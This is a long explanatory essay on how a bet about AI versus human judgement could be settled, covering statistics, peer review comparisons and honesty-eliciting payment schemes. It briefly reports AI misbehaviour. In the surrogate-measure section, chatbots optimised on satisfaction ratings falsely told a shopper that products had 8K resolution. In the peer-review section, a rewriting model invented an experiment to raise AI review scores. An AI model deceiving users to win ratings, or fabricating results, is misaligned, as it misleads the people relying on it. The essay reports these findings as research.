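Luck has reduced a difference of 20 points to 8. If the AI and the human make their mistakes independently, they choose differently in only 34% of cases, and the other cases can't show which is better. The human is ahead about one time in five after 20 cases, and about one time in fifty after 200. The bettors would need about 330 cases to have an 80% chance of seeing a lead for the AI that equally good contestants would produce less than 5% of the time.

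Detecting a smaller difference takes far more cases. If the AI picks the better prospect 85% of the time and the human 80%, the same calculation gives about 4,500.

It also assumes that luck in one case has nothing to do with luck in another. If 200 towns lie along ten rivers, twenty to a river, a dry decade on one river benefits everyone who chose payments there. If results for towns on the same river have a correlation of just 0.1, the 200 towns provide about as much information as 69 unrelated ones.

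### Choosing a measure and a date

The survey of Alder and Birch measures satisfaction in 2031, but the bettors could have chosen another measure or year. Suppose each town gets a grant of 10 million and a serious flood comes in the seventh year. Here are invented results for lives, money and fairness. The fairness measure is the gap between homeowners and renters in the share of their losses they recovered, so a smaller gap is better.

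| Measure | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from flooding or displacement | Alder 2, Birch 0: Birch wins | Alder 3, Birch 5: Alder wins |
| Public money spent | Alder 10 million, Birch 12 million: Alder wins | Alder 21 million, Birch 19 million: Birch wins |
| Gap between owners and renters | Alder 40 points, Birch 15 points: Birch wins | Alder 30 points, Birch 15 points: Birch wins |

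Alder's two early deaths were of elderly people who never recovered from having to move, while five Birch residents drowned in the later flood. Alder's wall was built on budget but was expensive to maintain. Someone who predicted that Alder would do better wins two of the six possible bets and loses four, even though nobody disputes the facts.

If we combine the measures into a total, we face the same choice when we decide how much weight to give each one. After ten years, Alder has had two fewer deaths than Birch and has spent 2 million more. On those two measures, Alder comes out ahead if preventing a death is worth more than 1 million. Fairness is even harder to include, because people disagree about what to measure. Someone who thinks fairness means equal protection from the next flood might well prefer the wall.

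The date also favours some people over others. Judging after one year suits families who need help now but leaves out people who will live by the river later. Judging after ten years gives those future residents some weight, but by then developers will have replaced the AI systems many times.

The bettors could make these choices matter less by counting only pairs in which one option does better on every measure at both dates. Like the filter for near-unanimous pairs, that rule would remove most of the hard cases, including Alder and Birch. The remaining pairs would test foresight more than judgement about what matters.

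### Early signs that mislead

Bettors who can't wait ten years may use a surrogate measure, an early result that stands in for the one they care about. Satisfaction after one year might stand in for satisfaction after ten. This works if the option that does better on the surrogate usually does better in the end.

Even when an early result predicts a later one, improving the early result may not improve the later one. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. The drugs also affected survival in ways that the heartbeat measurements didn't capture.

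Random errors in a surrogate tend to average out as cases are added. Errors that all favour one kind of option do more damage. Suppose satisfaction after one year picks the wrong town in 40 of 200 pairs, each time because payments please people sooner than walls do. An AI that always prefers payments gains an undeserved point on each of those 40 pairs, and adding more pairs of the same kind would only make its lead look more certain.

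A surrogate can also stop tracking value because someone optimizes for it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed this with small chatbots that advised shoppers. They trained the chatbots on satisfaction ratings that another AI, standing in for human raters, gave at the end of each conversation. The ratings rose during training, but the benefit to shoppers fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K screen resolution the customer needed.

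### Asking people how it went

Waiting until people have seen the result should give better ratings. Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people recruited online for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. Participants had a requirement, such as a particular screen resolution, and asked the chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

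| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A bet settled by the immediate ratings would have been close to a tie. In hindsight, one chatbot scored more than a point higher than the other, and its users were far less likely to regret what they had done.

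Hindsight worked well here partly because it gave participants a plain fact about the product, and partly because the researchers had told them what to want. The benefit score also depends on value judgements. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and a suitable product scores lower the more it costs compared with the cheapest suitable one. Few people would object to scoring televisions this way, but a town has no such list of requirements. Even in this simple setting, participants who bought nothing learned nothing, so their second ratings couldn't reflect a good product they had missed.

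Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, studied people who tossed a coin to help them make a decision they were stuck on. He invited them through his website, and their decisions ranged from divorce to changing their hair colour, according to *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. On important decisions, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change than those whose coin came up against it. They were also more satisfied with their decision, and happier six months later.

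The coin gives similar people different options, as a lottery between towns would, and averaging over many people evens out their luck. Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2016), an earlier version, instead reports in its abstract that people who made a change, whatever the coin showed, were substantially happier after two and six months. That is weaker evidence that change helps, because the people who changed may have had the most to gain.

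To illustrate how to estimate the effect of the change itself, suppose 60 of every 100 people whose coin came up for change make the change, while 40 of every 100 in the other group change anyway. On a ten-point scale, average happiness is 6.2 in the first group and 6.0 in the second. The coin altered the choices of about 20 people in 100. If it affected happiness only through those choices, changing made these people happier by an average of 1 point, which is the 0.2-point difference in happiness divided by the 0.2 difference in the share who changed. This estimate doesn't cover people who would have changed, or stayed, regardless of the coin.

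In standard economic theory, people who are truly undecided should on average end up equally happy whichever option they choose. *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release, quotes Levitt's advice to choose change whenever you can't decide. Someone who values loyalty could accept all of his evidence and still reject that advice, because they weren't staying in order to be happier six months later. The person they would have left might also rate the decision very differently.

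Choosing whom to ask can reverse the result, just as choosing raters could. Suppose 1,000 people lived in Alder before the flood. 900 stayed, and 70% of them are satisfied, while 100 left, and 20% of them are satisfied. In Birch, everyone stayed and 67% are satisfied. If the surveyors ask only current residents, Alder wins by 70% to 67%. If they also trace the people who left, Birch wins by 67% to 65%.

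### A bet that later events could settle

Suppose a government wants to know whether flooded villages recover faster when it repairs the homes itself or gives the families cash. It finds 400 pairs of similar villages on many rivers and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which village gets repairs and which gets cash. Before the work starts, the AI and a human contestant each predict which village in each pair will have the larger share of families back in their homes after a year.

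This could settle a bet because both bettors accept the measure before they know whom it favours, each option has a result in every pair, and there are enough pairs to detect a difference as large as the one between 90% and 70%. The measure still reflects a value judgement, since it ignores what the government spends, but that is not a problem if neither bettor objects.

Few choices meet all of these conditions. The government has to make the same kind of choice hundreds of times, be able to measure the results soon enough to be useful, and be willing to decide by tossing a coin, which officials will usually accept only if the options seem about equally good. They would not toss a coin over whether to evacuate a town, and nobody can run 400 trials of a new technology that will arrive once. A sceptic who expects AI to misjudge such outcomes could lose the bet on the villages and still have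 good reason to keep that view.

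## What happens when several standards are applied to the same judgements?

Peer review lets us compare standards directly, because researchers have applied most of them to the same kind of judgement. When scientists submit a paper to a journal or conference, other scientists read it and judge whether it should be accepted. Much of the evidence comes from NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences.

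### What reviewers are asked

At NeurIPS, a paper normally gets at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who leads their discussion and recommends a decision. Each reviewer gives an overall score from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10 (among the top 5% of accepted papers), with 6 meaning just good enough to accept. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reproduce the 2014 instructions, which told reviewers to consider technical quality, clarity, originality and significance, but not how much weight to give each. Two reviewers can therefore notice the same strengths but give different scores, as Ines and Kay did when they weighed property against community.

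There is no answer key for whether a paper deserved acceptance, and even the people who know a paper best disagree about it. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed on which was better about a third of the time.

### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran NeurIPS in 2014, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference, and the committees disagreed on 203, or 23% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

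The overall figure looks better than the one for accepted papers because most papers get rejected. The two 2021 committees agreed on about 77% of papers, but a program that rejected everything would have matched either committee just as often. The committees still did better than chance. If they had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers instead of about 23%, and each would have rejected about 77% of the other's choices. They agreed much less about which papers were the very best. One committee picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

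Discussion barely brought the committees closer. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end, after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed some of the chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48% of the replies, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence estimated from the 2014 scores that about half the variation, after correcting for how lenient each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

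An AI can agree with a human reviewer about as well as another human does. *Tech Overview*, by Jiang and Ng, describes their AI reviewer, often called the Stanford reviewer. It scores seven aspects of a paper and combines the scores using a formula fitted to human scores for 150 ICLR submissions. On 147 other submissions, its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two humans. These are the developers' own figures, and with so few papers the AI's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.54. An AI that perfectly predicted the average opinion of a large pool of reviewers would have a correlation of about √0.41, or 0.64, with a single reviewer.

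Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found much lower correlations when they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers without fitting the models to human scores. The correlation was 0.15 between an AI and a human, 0.14 between two humans and 0.49 between the two AIs. So an AI's scores again correlated with a human's about as well as another human's did, but the two AIs agreed much more with each other about which papers were better. They also gave much higher scores, averaging 7.3 and 6.1, against 4.3 for humans.

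The AIs may agree partly because they favour a certain style. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite each paper to appeal to an AI reviewer, without any new experiments, and scores rose by 0.45 points on average. In one case, the rewriting model invented an experiment and its results. People didn't score the rewritten papers, so we don't know whether human reviewers would also have scored them higher.

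Some of the human judgements in these comparisons may also involve AI. In a randomised experiment at ICML, another machine-learning conference, the organisers forbade some reviewers to use language models. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those reviewers said they had used one anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

### Predicting which papers get in

The conference's decision can also serve as a panel label, and each reviewer can be judged by how well their scores predict it. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the reviewer gave a randomly chosen accepted paper a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

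Humans do better on this measure. In Jiang and Ng's data, a single human score had an AUC of 0.84 and their AI's score had an AUC of 0.75. Baumann and colleagues compared average scores on 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and got AUCs of 0.82 for humans and 0.71 for AI.

But as Jiang and Ng point out, the human scores helped decide which papers got in. This gives reviewers the same advantage that Ines would have if the panel label included her own vote. If four reviewers scored every paper at random and the conference accepted the quarter with the highest averages, each reviewer would get an AUC of about 0.74, while an AI whose scores the conference never saw would get 0.5. The 0.84 for humans therefore partly reflects their influence on the decisions, while the 0.75 for Jiang and Ng's AI has to come from something in the papers.

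This explanation fits the figures of Baumann and colleagues less well. Their AI scores came from official ICLR reviews that a detection program had flagged as written by AI, so the chairs saw those scores too. But only 21% of all reviews were flagged, so a typical paper had more human reviews than AI ones, which made the human average steadier and more influential. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank to 0.80 for human scores against 0.75 for AI scores. The remaining gap could mean that people judged the papers better, or that the chairs gave less weight to reviews that read as if a machine had written them.

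The NeurIPS experiment allows a fairer test because neither committee influenced the other's decision. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) uses it as the human baseline for an AI reviewer. With equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so that rejecting everything would score only 50%, humans were right 66% of the time. The AI scored 69% on papers from before its training data ended and 66% on later ones, neither clearly different from the human score. But the AI and the committees judged different papers, so one set may have been easier.

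Equally accurate reviewers can still judge papers very differently. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) tested public AI review systems on 24 accepted and 24 rejected papers. The three that ran on Claude Opus would have accepted only 3%, 8% and 35% of the accepted papers. Two of them don't state a decision, so Jin inferred it from the review and counted unclear cases as rejections. The three systems also treated between 36% and 49% of their criticisms of accepted papers as reasons to reject, while the area chairs had treated none that way. The systems often noticed real weaknesses but exaggerated how much they mattered. A sceptic would expect AI to make the same mistake when judging outcomes.

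AI reviewers also seem to miss fine distinctions among the best papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models rated accepted ICLR papers higher than rejected ones, but their ratings, unlike human ratings, didn't separate papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. This may not be much of a failing, since two NeurIPS committees agreed on only three of their top papers.

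### Experts review the reviews

Experts can check what a review said instead of whether it reached the accepted verdict. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and weakest human reviewer of each paper.

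| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| Weakest human | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AIs made more mistakes than the best human, but a larger share of their criticisms passed all three tests. That lead was statistically clear for GPT-5.2.

These percentages probably make the AIs look better than they are. Each AI could make at most five criticisms and had to support them with quotations, while humans could make as many as they liked in any form. A reviewer who keeps only their five best points will have a higher success rate. The best humans produced about twice as many criticisms that passed every test as GPT-5.2 did, 544 against 259 (counting a criticism twice if two experts passed it).

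When the scientists compared whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best of the three human reviewers on 49% of papers, and the other two AIs did so on 30% and 32%. An AI exactly as good as the three humans would beat the best of them on 25% of papers and the weakest on 75%. The AIs matched or beat the weakest human on 60% to 73%. Since ties counted in the AIs' favour, the results suggest that GPT-5.2 was at least as good as a typical reviewer and the other two were close to one or slightly worse.

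The experts' ratings are not an answer key either. Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms, and they agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant the correct ones were. The study also can't show whether an AI would have spotted a paper that deserved rejection, because journals had published all 82 papers.

An AI that can replace one reviewer may not be able to replace a panel. Kim and colleagues estimated that two human reviewers made the same criticism in about 3% of possible pairings, while two AIs did so in 21%. One AI raised 27% of the points a given human had made, about the same as a second human did (26%). But all three AIs together raised only 46% of that human's points, although they commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the human had commented on. However, 26% of the AIs' criticisms were ones no human had made,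 and experts judged about 82% of those correct.

Other studies in which people judged reviews mostly favour AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two comparisons at medical journals with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

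### Counting citations years later

Citations, the number of later papers that refer to a paper, are an outcome anyone can count. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and citations among the 414 accepted papers. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

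This doesn't prove that the reviewers judged badly. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which left little variation to correlate with citations. Reviewers also weren't trying to predict citations with that score. The form had a separate question about likely impact, and the answers to it correlated slightly better with citations (0.16). The best predictor was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews (0.25), perhaps because clear papers are easier both to judge and to cite. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that ICLR scores didn't track how far papers later changed the direction of research, and suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit instead.

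Studies conflict on whether human or AI scores correlate better with citations. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the correlation was 0.57 for human scores and 0.24 to 0.38 for the three best AI methods. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), it was only 0.14 for human scores and 0.21 for those of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. Human reviewers may also have an unfair advantage here, as they did in predicting acceptance, because their scores help a paper get into a well-known conference, where more people will see and cite it.

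A developer can also train an AI for this standard. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise long-term impact. On 1,000 highly cited papers, the model's scores were closer to the citation counts than human reviewers' scores were, with scores and citation counts scaled to the same ten-point range. But the model was typically off by about 5.0 points and the humans by 5.4, so neither would help much in predicting how influential a paper will be.

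### Comparing the verdicts

In the table below, an AI counts as "about as reliable as humans" if its result is at least as good as the human one or too close to tell apart.

| Standard | Source | Humans | AI | About as reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with one reviewer | Jiang and Ng | 0.41 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Average score, compared with humans' | Baumann and colleagues | 4.3 | 6.1 and 7.3 | No |
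| Matching an independent committee | *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* | 66% | 66–69% | Yes |
| Predicting acceptance (AUC) | Jiang and Ng | 0.84 | 0.75 | No |
| Predicting acceptance (AUC) | Baumann and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.71 | No |
| Share of criticisms that pass every test | Kim and colleagues | 48% (best human) | 50–60% | Yes |
| Repeated criticisms within a panel | Kim and colleagues | 3% | 21% | No, as a panel |
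| Correlation with citations | *Comparative Evaluation* | 0.57 | 0.24–0.38 | No |
| Correlation with citations | *Pre-review to Peer review* | 0.14 | 0.21 | Yes |

Some of these differences must come from the standard, because the AI and the papers stayed the same. Jiang and Ng's AI passes if it has to agree with a reviewer and fails if it has to predict acceptance, which the human's score helped decide. In Kim and colleagues' study, the same reviews look better when experts count the share of good criticisms than when they compare whole reviews with the best human's. *Comparative Evaluation* ranked five AI methods by their match with reviewers' scores, with citations and with ICLR's decisions, and got a different order each time. The method that correlated best with citations correlated at only 0.24 with reviewers' scores. It still predicted citations after the researchers controlled for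 those scores, so it had probably detected something the reviewers missed. A bettor who used the reviewers' scores as the standard would have counted that against the method.

The two citation results use nearly the same standard, so they differ for other reasons. The studies used different models and different papers, and even the human correlation was four times as high in one as in the other. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the reversal comes from the AI. The correlation between two human reviewers also differed, at 0.41 in Jiang and Ng's sample and 0.14 in Baumann and colleagues' sample, perhaps partly because Baumann and colleagues used scores from before reviewers had discussed the papers. An AI with a correlation of 0.25 would have lost to the reviewers in the first sample and easily beaten those in the second.

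Newer models might pass some of the tests that earlier models failed, especially those on citations or the size of the scores. But human reviewers would still have the advantage of helping to decide which papers are accepted. Someone betting on AI should therefore insist on an independent committee, while a sceptic who knew these results would prefer the conference's own decisions.

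## Can people be paid for honest judgements that are never checked?

A rater paid a fixed fee to judge 200 pairs earns the same whether she reads them or ticks A every time. She may also read them carefully but hide her view, perhaps because she knows that the council paying her built the wall.

When a later event will settle a question, the organisers can pay raters according to the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. But no event will settle the flood pair. For such cases, economists and computer scientists have designed payments that depend only on what the raters report and are meant to make honesty the most profitable policy.

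### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest method pays a rater for giving the same answer as another rater. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) use an example to explain what goes wrong. The example adapts easily to flood relief. Suppose half of all relief schemes are good and half are poor, and a rater finds a good scheme satisfactory 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time.

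Pia finds a scheme unsatisfactory. That makes it more likely that the scheme is poor, but the next rater still has a 54% chance of finding it satisfactory. If Pia earns money only for agreeing with that rater, she can expect to earn more by saying "satisfactory".

Peer prediction, the method Miller and colleagues propose, instead pays Pia for how well her report predicts the other rater's:

1. Pia reports what she found.
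2. The organisers work out what her report implies about the next rater. If she says "satisfactory", the next rater has a 71% chance of saying the same. If she says "unsatisfactory", the chance that the next rater says "satisfactory" is 54%.
3. They look at what the next rater actually said, and pay Pia the logarithm of the probability that step 2 gave to that answer.

These logarithms are negative, so the organisers add a constant to keep the payments above zero. Before the constant, Pia can expect:

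- if she honestly says "unsatisfactory": 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- if she says "satisfactory": 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Lying costs her money because it makes the organisers bet 71% on something she believes is only 54% likely. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself if she trusts the organisers to do it. They can also multiply all the payments by the same number to make careful reading worth her time, without making lies more attractive.

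But honesty is Pia's best strategy only if the other raters are honest. If everyone always says "satisfactory", each of them gets ln 0.71 = −0.34 every time, compared with an average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest. A rater who alone said "unsatisfactory" would get ln 0.54 = −0.62, so nobody gains by switching. Economists call this an equilibrium. In this one, the raters earn more than they would by all being honest, and the organisers learn nothing about the schemes.

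With many similar items, the organisers can pay less to people who always give the same answer. That won't catch raters who all follow the same superficial cue, such as whether the last sentence mentions a death, because their answers vary from pair to pair and match each other almost perfectly. Experiments on such payment schemes are fairly few and their results mixed, according to Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*.

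Another problem arises when raters report one after another and each is scored against the next. The last rater has nobody to be scored against, so she has no reason to be honest. The rater before her then has no reason either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest ending the chain in a ring. With ten raters, the organisers could score the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and keep their answers secret until all three are in.

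The organisers also need the 85%, the 45% and the share of good schemes before they can pay anyone. Peker's method in *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* needs only one number, the share of "yes" answers that people expect beforehand. Raters trade an asset that starts at that price and ends up worth the actual share. If the price is 60 cents and 70% of people say "yes", a buyer makes 10 cents. Someone whose answer is "yes" has some reason to think that "yes" is more common than expected, so she buys, and someone whose answer is "no" sells. In an online experiment, people in such a market were more likely to admit to stigmatised behaviour that they could easily have denied. This is evidence that the payments can make people more honest, at least about themselves.

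### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published a method in 2004 that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the raters will give each answer. The organisers don't have to know anything in advance about how opinions are related, because the predictions supply it. A rater who gives answer *k* scores

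ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of raters who gave answer *j*, y_j is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, p_j is the rater's own prediction, and the sum runs over all the answers. The first part is positive if the rater's answer was more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, and α sets its weight.

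Suppose the three people who chose A in the flood pair predicted that 35% would choose A, and the seven who chose B predicted 15%. The geometric averages are then 19.3% for A and 78.4% for B (they needn't add up to 100%). With α = 1, the scores are:

| | Chose A (3 people) | Chose B (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | ln(0.30 / 0.193) = +0.44 | ln(0.70 / 0.784) = −0.11 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.07 |
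| Total | +0.43 | −0.19 |

The people who chose A earn a bonus although they lost the vote, because A was more common than the panel predicted.

Ines didn't know that when she answered. She still had reason to be honest, because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. She prefers A, so she thinks A is fairly common and expects people who prefer B to underestimate it. She should therefore expect more people to choose A than the average prediction suggests. Someone who prefers B can reason the same way about B. One of them will be disappointed, but neither could expect to do better by giving the other answer.

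Prelec's proof assumes that all raters start with the same expectations about how opinions are distributed, and that raters who hold the same opinion would draw the same conclusion from it. It also assumes a very large number of raters. In a panel of ten, Ines's own answer moves A's share by ten percentage points. Later researchers have produced versions of the method for small groups. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists projects that apply the method to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts.

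The same two questions can also be used to choose an answer. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also realise that others will get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, even if it gets fewer than half. Across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made roughly a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

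On the flood pair, the panel predicted on average that 21% would choose A, and 30% did, so A is surprisingly popular and the method counts the AI's choice as right. But every question in those experiments had a known answer, which is how the researchers could count errors. A minority's answer will often be surprisingly popular if its members know something others have missed, but also if they keep their view quiet, perhaps because it sounds heartless to prefer a wall to one's neighbours. We can't tell from the votes and predictions alone which kind of minority chose A.

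### Markets that close without an event

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade a contract that pays a dollar if some event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. A self-resolving market pays traders without anyone checking whether an event happened. In its simplest form, the payment depends on the market's own final price.

This may work better than its apparent circularity suggests. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) argue in *Self-resolving information markets* that because the question is the only thing all the traders can see, they will come to take it at face value and bet as if someone were going to check the answer. In their laboratory experiment, people traded much the same way in self-resolving markets as in ordinary ones. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* reports a further comparison that supports this idea.

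*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, is more doubtful and compares such a market to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It also gives little weight to a market on whether scientific findings would hold up, which got 75% of its predictions right. The organisers paid out on the final prices because the repeat studies were taking too long, but the traders had expected an ordinary market, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how people behave when they know that nobody will check.

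The more serious problem is manipulation. In an ordinary market, a trader who pushes the price the wrong way loses money, once the event has happened, to whoever pushed it back. If the final price determines the payouts instead, traders who oppose a manipulator aren't reliably rewarded, and he may be able to set the price wherever he likes. Similar trading in a laboratory is weak evidence of what would happen if a large bet depended on the price.

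Srinivasan and colleagues designed their market to avoid the circularity. For the flood pair, it would work like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability that B is the better outcome.
2. After each forecast, the organisers draw lots, and the market ends with a fixed probability, say 4%.
3. The last forecaster's probability, *r*, becomes the reference.
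4. The last few forecasters, say five, get a flat fee. Everyone else gets paid for moving the market towards *r*.

Someone who moves the forecast from *q₀* to *q* earns

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

If Kay moves the market's forecast from 50% to 60%, she earns 0.08 when the last forecaster says 75% and loses 0.06 when the last forecaster says 40%. With these settings, the market has 25 forecasters on average, and each has about an 18% chance of being among the five who get the flat fee.

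The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast, so he should be the best-informed person available and a reasonable stand-in for the truth, if there is one. The organisers can't simply score Kay against the next person, because her forecast would influence his. Two confident forecasts that agree pay better than two hesitant ones, so she would be tempted to exaggerate her confidence to raise his. Having several people with their own information forecast in between reduces both her influence and her temptation to exaggerate.

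The number of people needed in between depends on how much each of them knows. Suppose every forecaster has a simple hunch in favour of A or B that is right 70% of the time. By the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues, six later forecasters are enough to make honesty strictly the best policy, provided the others are honest. This exact result depends on how finely people's information varies. If the organisers don't know that, they can use an approximate result, which limits how much anyone could gain by lying. For the same hunches and a market at 50%, keeping that gain below 0.01 takes 44 later forecasters. All 200 pairs would then need 8,800 forecasts from people paid only a flat fee.

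Both results assume that forecasters are rational, don't mind risk and share the same starting beliefs. They also assume that different hunches lead to different forecasts, that every hunch carries some information, and that once you know the true answer, knowing one person's hunch doesn't help you predict another's. That last assumption fails if everyone has read the same newspaper article about river walls.

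The design discourages empty agreement better than basic peer prediction does. If everyone just repeats the previous forecast, nobody improves on it, so nobody earns anything beyond the flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues call experimental tests the most important next step.

A manipulator could still be the last forecaster. If 5 of 50 forecasters are pushing the same way, one of them will come last about 10% of the time. This makes manipulation harder than if someone could set the price at will, but the two bettors have far more at stake than the forecasters. Someone who has bet 10,000 dollars on the result would happily pay a few friends to lose small sums in the market.

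Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, mainly to reduce the effect of uninformed people. Averaging five forecasts cuts a single manipulator's influence to a fifth, but if each forecaster has a 10% chance of being a manipulator, the chance that at least one of the five is a manipulator is about 41%. They also suggest placing trusted people at the end. That would keep manipulators out, but the bettors would have to agree on whom to trust, and those people's views would then determine the result.

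### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other team's median answer. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict them is to do the same.

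As with peer prediction, laziness can be stable, meaning that nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and winning a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and each outcome would be stable. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three forecasters always does the serious work, only the 500 million answer remains stable. This assumes that careful people will arrive at the same number.

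The method might also discourage people from using information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams find most information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of coming across an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They suggest keeping team membership anonymous to guard against friends coordinating across teams.

They tested the idea on questions with answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes by getting close to the actual figures. Another competed by getting close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery. Errors are measured here relative to the control group's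 average, so a lower number is better:

| | Scored against the facts | Scored against the superforecasters | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, single best guesses | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Median error, full range of estimates | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |

People scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than those scored against the facts on the full range of estimates (p = 0.03), but the gap on single best guesses could easily be chance. Both groups clearly beat the control group, so expecting to be compared with good forecasters seems to motivate people nearly as well as expecting to be checked against the facts. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

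In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe these effects directly. Karger and colleagues report that the forecasters converged and that their recommendations look sensible with hindsight. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending the method to judgements such as how insightful an explanation is, which are closer to judgements of value.

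### When raters differ in what they value

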